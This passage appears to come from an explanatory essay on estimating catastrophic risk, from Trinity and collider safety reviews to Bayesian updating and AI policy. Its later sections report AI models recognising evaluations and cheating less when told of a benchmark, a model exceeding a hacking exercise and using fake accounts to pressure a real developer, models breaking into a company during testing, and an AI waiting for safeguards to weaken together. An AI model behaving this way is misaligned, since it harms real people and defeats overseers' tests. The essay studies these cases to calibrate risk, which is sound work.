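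A fusion fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy than it loses. The three physicists therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they had no measurements, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough. Even under these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could have reached them. The physicists nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experiments behind it were poor.

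In another well-known version of the story, the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and went ahead. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces this version to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance were more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number as if it were an estimate of the risk. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

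Bethe was surely right about the physics, and later calculations agreed with him. It is also hard to see how comparing energy gains and losses could have produced a figure just under three in a million. Compton may have been describing the largest risk he would accept, or Buck may have misunderstood him. But "simply impossible" is the conclusion of an argument that could have contained a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example of such a mistake from the same laboratory. In 1954 the laboratory's designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

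### Safety reviews of particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, critics worried about three ways it might destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole, cause empty space to collapse into a more stable state, or make a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

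Physicists answered that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying them. But debris from a cosmic ray usually flies off at great speed, while a head-on collision in a collider can leave debris that moves slowly enough to do harm. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets these collisions made would slow down, end up in new stars and destroy those stars. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, Dar's team calculated that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year.

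Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticized these bounds in 2004. He found misstated probabilities in different versions of the paper and in RHIC's own safety report, and he objected that the bounds were too weak to be reassuring. A bound of two in a billion per year comes to two in a hundred million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and few regulators would approve an ordinary experiment on that basis. But a bound is the highest risk the evidence allows, not a best guess, and the physicists had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower.

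A year later, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom became the first to publish the objection that the argument from survival ignored the anthropic shadow. They corrected for it by comparing the Earth's age with that of other planets, and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right that this bias does not exist, the original argument may not have needed the correction.

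The best of the reviews concerns black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) gave three arguments, each needed only if the previous ones fail. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made similar ones that got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

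Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is that reliable. A physicist who produced a new safety argument every second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10¹⁸, and some would surely have been wrong.

### The model error formula

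Ord and colleagues turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the public wants to know P(X):

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

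P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from model error.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that a scientific argument contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The strangelet argument has about 30 steps, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall.

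The other number, P(X|not A), is much harder to justify. Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If a reader thought the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument was only one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, and the correction would hardly matter. People who use the formula have to estimate this number themselves and state it. They can reduce model error by finding independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did, or by having a separate team look for faults.

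For AI, model error matters most to people with extreme estimates. Suppose three people each admit a 30% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and each would put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it were flawed.

| Risk if the reasoning is sound | Risk after allowing for model error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 68% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |

The pessimist's estimate falls by 27 percentage points, the sceptic's rises 150-fold, and the middle one barely changes. The 30% and 5% are only illustrations, but anyone who keeps an estimate near 0% or 100% has to claim a level of reliability for their reasoning that even physicists have trouble reaching.

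### How AI compares

| | Asteroids | Climate | Bombs and colliders | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism known? | yes | mostly, for temperature | mostly | disputed |
| Are there relevant data? | positions of the asteroid itself | decades of measurements | laboratory results, cosmic rays, old stars | behavior of today's systems |
| Is feedback frequent? | nightly | clear only over decades | rare | constant for performance, none for catastrophe |
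| Does the hazard react to people? | no | no, but emissions depend on people | no | possibly |

An estimate of a catastrophe's probability can be defensible even if no such catastrophe has been observed. Physicists can defend a very low estimate of the chance that a particle collider will destroy the planet, because cosmic rays provide a natural test at higher energies than the collider's. AI has no comparable test, since we can't observe other planets where a superintelligence was built and count how many are still inhabited.

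The last row of the table shows the most serious difference. If AI systems can tell when someone is testing them, more tests of the same kind could make people more confident without making their forecasts more accurate. Astronomers don't have this problem, because watching an asteroid doesn't change its course, so each observation improves their predictions. Forecasts of nuclear war have a related difficulty because they depend on what governments decide, though governments at least understand roughly what their opponents want.

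Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that AI differs from other engineering risks only in degree, because engineers often have to rely on judgment too. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68. Price is right that informed judgment can be better than an official number. But the engineers were judging seals and turbines they had built and tested, and no one has that kind of experience with a superintelligence.

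### Calculating the risk of losing control

The closest thing AI has to a physical law is the *scaling law*. As developers use more computing power to train a language model, its average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve,

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is the computing power and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to small models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. That is an impressive forecast, made in advance and about a system that didn't exist yet. But the curve covers only how well a model predicts text. Two models with the same error could behave very differently when someone asks them to shut down.

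Some researchers want to apply a method from nuclear power, in which engineers list every combination of failures that could cause an accident and estimate the likelihood of each by multiplying the measured failure rates of the parts. For AI, the parts might be a monitor, a human reviewer and an off switch. Multiplication works for pumps and valves because they mostly fail at random, and engineers can measure how often one fault disables several of them. An AI trying to escape could wait until all three safeguards were weak, so multiplying their average failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

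The most direct proposal came in 2025, when Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. They named it after the physicist in Buck's story. To try to measure part of it, they had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for sabotaged computer code. They rated the players on the scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then calculated how often a chain of supervisors, each a little stronger than the last, would successfully oversee a system rated 400 points above the first supervisor. The result was 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three.

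Tegmark puts the Compton constant above 90%, but this is his own judgment and doesn't follow from the games. The researchers told the stronger system to try to win, so the results are probabilities that oversight fails if an AI tries to defeat it. The games don't measure whether a future AI would try, which is a large part of what believers and sceptics disagree about.

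## How estimates should change with evidence, and how they have changed

Logic limits how an estimate of the chance that people will lose control of AI should change over time, even though the event may never happen. These limits apply even though the chance can't be derived from physics and nobody can yet score the estimates. Carlsmith applied them to himself in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, after noticing that impressive new models kept making him more worried, although he had expected them to be impressive.

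### Expected changes must cancel out

Suppose a person is about to learn whether some finding E is true, and E bears on a claim H. Afterwards their credence in H will be either P(H given E) or P(H given not E). The average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, comes to

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

A consistent person's present credence in a hypothesis H, written P(H), equals the credence they expect to have in the future, on average. If they expected their credence to rise on average, they would already have a reason to raise it.

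The direction of the next change can still be predictable. When asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3% chance of hitting Earth, astronomers expected the figure to fall to zero. The small chance that it would jump to 100% balanced the likely small fall.

The rule also limits how far a credence is likely to climb. Suppose a well-calibrated person gives each of 1,000 unrelated claims a credence of 1%, so about ten are true. At least a tenth of the claims whose credence ever reaches 10% must be true, so at most about 100 claims can reach it. In general, someone with credence *p* should assign a probability of at most *p*/*q* to ever reaching a higher credence *q*. Someone at 1% therefore has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2% and a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

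This most constrains people with extreme views. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later said even that was too high. Someone with this estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever rise to 1%. If they think some future model might well raise it that far, their current estimate is too low.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. According to Bensinger and colleagues, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Assuming no such response, they give survival less than a 10% chance, so they should see less than a 20% chance that anything they learn will ever lower their estimate of extinction to even odds.

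Estimates that swing with mood, as Carlsmith's did between 1% and 10% in 2021, also break the rule. A consistent person at 1% would see less than a 1% chance of their estimate rising to 10%, falling back to 1% and then rising to 10% again. Anyone whose estimate does this regularly is not learning something new each time. Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the average of someone's estimates over many moods is probably better than their latest estimate.

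All of this assumes that the future self will have learned something. People who are afraid of flying may know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board, but that gives them no reason to think so now. Carlsmith chose to trust his future self about AI because that self would have seen the systems. A reader who thinks a vivid demonstration would frighten people more than it should could reasonably choose not to trust their future self.

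### When worry should rise steadily

Grace also gave Carlsmith an example in which people should expect to become more worried even though they will probably be fine. People on a boat going down a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, they will see a sign saying so at the one-mile mark. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. Most likely they will find no sign, which will mean there is a waterfall and raise their risk to 10%.

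Someone may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070, that it will bring a small risk of catastrophe, and that nobody will learn much about the size of that risk beforehand. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe should rise only slightly as AGI gets closer, and fall if the systems prove safe. Similarly, the people in the boat can raise their estimate from 8% to 10% when they find no sign, but not to 50% unless they also learn something about the size of the waterfall.

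Carlsmith decided that his own 2021 estimate had failed this test. He had given advanced planning systems a 65% chance and catastrophe a 5% chance, which implied a risk of about 8% once the systems existed. But he realized that when he encountered them, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would justify. Soon afterwards he more than doubled the 5%, a change he should have considered at most 50% likely. He thinks people should say "oops" and correct an old number rather than defend it for the sake of consistency.

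### What a passed safety test shows

How far a finding should move an estimate depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a new model is dangerous, and safe models pass the test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and hardly changes the tester's estimate.

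| How often dangerous models pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 49% |

A pass is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. If dangerous models recognized tests so well that they passed 99% of the time, a pass would even raise the figure slightly, to 5.2%.

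More tests help if their results are independent. If dangerous models pass each test half the time, ten passes in a row would lower the estimate from 5% to less than 0.01%. But if a model that passes one test passes them all, perhaps because the same trick works on each, ten passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the estimate stays at 2.7%.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a test version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

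Signs that a model has noticed a test are weak evidence that it is dangerous, because a safe model of the same ability would notice too. But they make a pass less informative, since a dangerous model that suspects a test can behave well until the test is over. Anyone who lowered their estimate from 5% to 2.7% after a pass should therefore raise it part of the way back to 5%, even though the model has not misbehaved.

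A model can also consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior. A reader would need those estimates to work out how often a dangerous model would pass.

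In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that included a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when it was told in one extra line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

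If the runs are independent, a tester who ran Fable 5.2 ten times without the line would have less than a 2% chance of seeing no cheating. With the line, the chance would be almost 50%. But the comparison covers a single environment, and peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. In other tests, Fable 5.2 misreported what was in its own code, so suspecting a test doesn't seem to suppress every kind of dishonesty.

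### Incidents and outside reviews

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

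The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications were invalid. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to think the setting is simulated. That seems right, because an excuse a model can always produce doesn't make the behavior much less worrying.

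How far the incident should move someone's estimate depends mostly on how likely they had thought such an incident was if AI turns out well, and few people wrote that down. People who expect AI to turn out well also expect some accidents along the way. Suppose an observer who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% had thought an incident like this 90% likely by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and 60% likely if it isn't. They should move to about 7%. If they had thought it only 10% likely without a coming catastrophe, they should move to about 32%.

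Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' recognizing that they were being tested. Scores would improve in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right. Evidence from ordinary use, or from tests the models can't recognize, might.

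Reviews of company safety claims need the same care. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

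This review is a good reason to expect little catastrophic harm from the models of July 2026. It should hardly change anyone's estimate for 2036, because companies are trying to build the abilities those models lack. Hubinger and most sceptics already thought current models posed little risk, so the finding doesn't favor either side.

Even the limits of a model's abilities are hard to measure. The tasks METR (2026) used to test Mythos 5 in June were too easy to put an upper bound on what the model could do, though METR still thought it probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found a low risk of catastrophe from the July models, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated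 research.

### Predictions made in advance

People who make a prediction beforehand can't adjust it to fit the evidence. In 2023 Carlsmith listed comforting evidence that a sceptic might expect to see, such as another slump in AI progress or an absence of deception and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). He meant the list as a challenge to sceptics, who should on the whole expect good news. If they secretly expect to become more worried, something may be wrong with their estimate.

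Some worried researchers made predictions too. In May 2026, AISI forecast that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. However, AISI assessed its own forecast, and did so after only seven months.

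The clearest predictions for the next few years come from a November conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The likelihood ratio would favor Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 (0.5/0.2) if this happens and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 (0.8/0.5) if it doesn't. Either result would be useful evidence about their views on the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about whether such systems would harm people.

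| Prediction | Who made or needed it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slumps | sceptics, on Carlsmith's list | wrong so far |
| No signs of deception or reward hacking | sceptics, on Carlsmith's list | wrong |
| Smaller failures come before any catastrophe | Carlsmith, and sceptics who expect many tries | right so far |
| AI agents become harder to oversee | AISI | right so far |
| Testers find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | a crux for both sides in the 2023 debate | open until 2030 |
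| Superintelligence in 2027 | Kokotajlo | open |
| By 2027, AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and have robots fold laundry at about human speed | Erdil | open |

Sceptics who counted on slow progress or well-behaved models have predicted badly, while those who expected visible failures that people could study and correct have done better. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes another such failure, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing in July. People noticed the break-in, which supports the gradual view, but worried researchers also expected capable agents to overstep their limits, so these failures fit both views.

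### Can a claim of "no warning" be tested?

Some people who fear AI say that everything may look fine until a system is strong enough to win. If a calm period is equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, its likelihood ratio is 1, and they are right not to change their estimates because of it. For example, someone who puts a 10% chance on catastrophe between 2032 and 2036, and no chance on it earlier, should still say 10% after a quiet 2031.

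But the same person can't then count every alarming incident as support. Suppose they think an incident has a 50% chance of happening, and that it would raise their credence from 10% to 15%. The average of their possible later credences must equal their current 10%, so a period without an incident must lower their credence to 5%. Carlsmith remembers a conversation in 2018 in which someone worried about AI offered to accept empirical arguments for concern, but only abstract ones for comfort. The remark was offhand, but accepting empirical arguments in only one direction would break this rule.

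The incidents of 2026 have already refuted the strongest version of the claim, that there will be no warning signs. The remaining, narrower claim is that the system that matters will hide its aims better than earlier ones did. Researchers can test parts of this by checking whether models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and whether the difference grows as models become more capable. The comparison of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is a first, very small test of this kind, and the result is what someone who believes the claim would have predicted.

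Tests on weaker AI systems can't show whether a system strong enough to take over would try to. Barnett and colleagues are therefore partly right that the theory is hard to falsify. The untestable part could still be true, but only argument can support it, and argument alone is a poor basis for a credence of 95% or more. A prediction with a date is easier to test. If the superintelligence Kokotajlo predicted hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, he will have been wrong about the date, whatever he thinks about warning signs.

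### Revisions about speed

Someone who thinks only very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe can split their estimate in two:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(powerful AI by that date) × P(catastrophe if it arrives).

News about the pace of research changes estimates of the first factor, and news about behavior and control mostly changes estimates of the second. Many recent revisions have been to the first.

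The LEAP panel provides the best measure of such changes because its members were asked the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

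The upward shift was real, but most people moved little. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) went up by more than a point, and 11% (about 29) went down by more than a point.

The scale measures importance, not harm, so a panelist could move from 7 to 9 without becoming more afraid of AI. Electricity scores 8, and few people think it has done more harm than good. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

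Others have shortened their forecasts since then. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, now thinks enormous changes may come within months rather than years. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) cites an interview with Paul Christiano as one reason, so the two men's views aren't independent evidence. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' weak learning abilities were holding them back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that by November he expected superintelligence by 2030.

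METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is also evidence about speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgment, and should probably change their minds less than if they could see the data.

### Revisions about danger

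Christiano has changed his mind about both the speed and the danger of AI. He had long expected AI to develop gradually, but he was already worried. In *My views on “doom”* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without a deadline. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said he used these numbers to state his beliefs and had not derived them from a model.

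His first reason was that AI might fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years, and that capabilities could then improve very rapidly. His second was that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could give the agents a motive to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. Christiano wrote that this had long seemed possible in theory, and that recent incidents suggested the problem was not only theoretical.

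In November he gave several more numbers, which are easy to mix up:

| Date | Christiano's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4% | irreversible loss of control within a year |
| 9 September | 15% | the same, within three years |
| November lectures | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can |
| November lectures | "maybe 20 percent" | within a year, misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally |
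| 16 November | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover within a year |
| 16 November | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slows down |

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes clear that Christiano's coin-flip estimate is conditional. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by presenting the estimate as a forecast for "the next year or so", although Christiano gives no date for it in the words Wilkins quotes. The 20% figure covers collateral damage as well as takeover, so it should be higher than a figure for takeover alone.

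Christiano may have revised his one-year estimate only slightly over ten weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reads his remark as a rise from 4% to 10%. But 4% is already more like 10% than 1% if we compare ratios, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. If he did go from 4% to 10%, that was consistent with the bound, which allowed up to a 40% chance of such a rise.

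Constantin reports that Christiano cited hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, along with METR's findings. The mathematical results are evidence about capability and speed. As an illustration, suppose he thought a takeover 30% likely if superintelligence arrived. Raising the chance of its arrival within a year from 13% to 33% would then raise his overall estimate of a takeover from 4% to 10%, even if his view of how dangerous superintelligence would be stayed the same. He gave no such breakdown in September. He is also worried about that danger. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

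Prominent people who became less worried in 2026 are much harder to name. That may be because the evidence pointed toward more danger. But people have less reason to announce that they have stopped worrying, and reporters have less reason to write about it. In the 2023 debate, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and the public knows this only because researchers asked for their estimates before and after. LEAP's roughly 29 downward revisions became known in the same way, though they were about AI's importance rather than its danger. To find out whether informed people are becoming more afraid of AI, the institute would have to publish a similar comparison of the same people's answers over time for its question about global catastrophe.

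## Whether to act on estimates that cannot be checked

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while informed people put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to more than 90%. Waiting for agreement doesn't avoid the decision, because companies will keep building more capable systems. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that officials should ignore these estimates and look for policies that don't depend on them.

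### What a government owes its citizens

A government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast has to give reasons, unlike someone predicting the winner of the Kentucky Derby, whom everyone is free to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal democracy shouldn't impose such restrictions on the basis of contested beliefs that a reasonable person could reject, especially when the policy is a heavy burden and falls on some people more than others. If a government restricted the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and researchers harmed by the policy could fairly ask how anyone knows the danger is real.

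A forecaster could base an estimate on past cases, as an insurer does with the records of similar drivers, but there is no agreement on which past cases are comparable to AI. A forecaster could also calculate a probability from a model of the process that produces the outcome. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact in a similar way. Nobody has a comparable model of how future AI systems, companies and governments will behave.

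That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone could offer. For instance, an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

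A good track record is not enough reason to trust an estimate that cannot be checked, because a forecaster can have one and still habitually exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, they would need around a hundred million questions before the first was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score. But about a thousand would be enough for the logarithmic score if both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, because luck would affect both scores in much the same way. Such a test could identify forecasters who avoid very low probabilities, though it wouldn't show who is right about AI.

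### Uncertainty in both directions

A person can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, because they think restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that this is also a confident claim about existential risk, and if high estimates have no sound basis, neither does this one. Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have a rough idea of what counts as a low estimate. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which would put the limit at about 0.015%.

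Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on high estimates, because people use those to argue for restrictions. Governments treat most activities this way, but not all. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before selling it. A citizen who puts the risk from AI at 10% could complain that the government is letting companies endanger her on the contested belief that AI is safe enough. The demand for public reasons is fair, but it applies to permitting a danger as well as to restricting it.

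A product manager at Metaculus, who had earlier worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make predictions, but in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion is changing. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

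The reply also imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. When the attack happens, the sceptic moves to one in a thousand and the worried person moves only to 10.2%. The example is meant to show how stating numbers makes each person's expectations clear, but the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand means the sceptic's starting estimate should have been at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure. This mistake could not have been found if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible, which is a good argument for writing numbers down.

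These are reasons to use probabilities for thinking and arguing, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose that use. They are happy for academics to forecast existential risk, and they want governments to use forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's economic effects. The remaining dispute is whether a number that helps people think is good enough to justify a burdensome restriction. The Ukraine forecast doesn't settle that, because it concerned a familiar kind of event and anyone could score it within weeks.

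### From the size of a risk to the effect of a policy

An official choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, and p(doom) doesn't provide that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organization RAND, point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them. This view suits him as the head of an AI company, but it is hard to dispute, and it leads him to reject the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

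Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that AI has no clear baseline for measuring a policy's effect. For an asteroid, the useful figure is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies work on controlling their systems anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what a forecast that assumed "no safety measures" would describe.

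Suppose, though, that a measure would reduce the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9.9%. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the expected number of lives saved is

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

The expected number of lives saved is an average over possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the measure makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. If the measure costs $100 billion, each expected life saved costs about $12,000, which is a bargain for a government willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life.

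The measure in this example removes a hundredth of the total risk. If it always removes a hundredth, its value depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

| Risk of extinction without the measure | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 million | $12,000 |
| 1% | 830,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.01% | 8,300 | $12 million |

If the estimate of 10% was a thousand times too high, the bottom row applies and the measure is slightly too expensive. A $1 billion measure would still be worth buying, at $120,000 per life. An error of this size therefore matters most for expensive measures, which are also the ones people argue about most.

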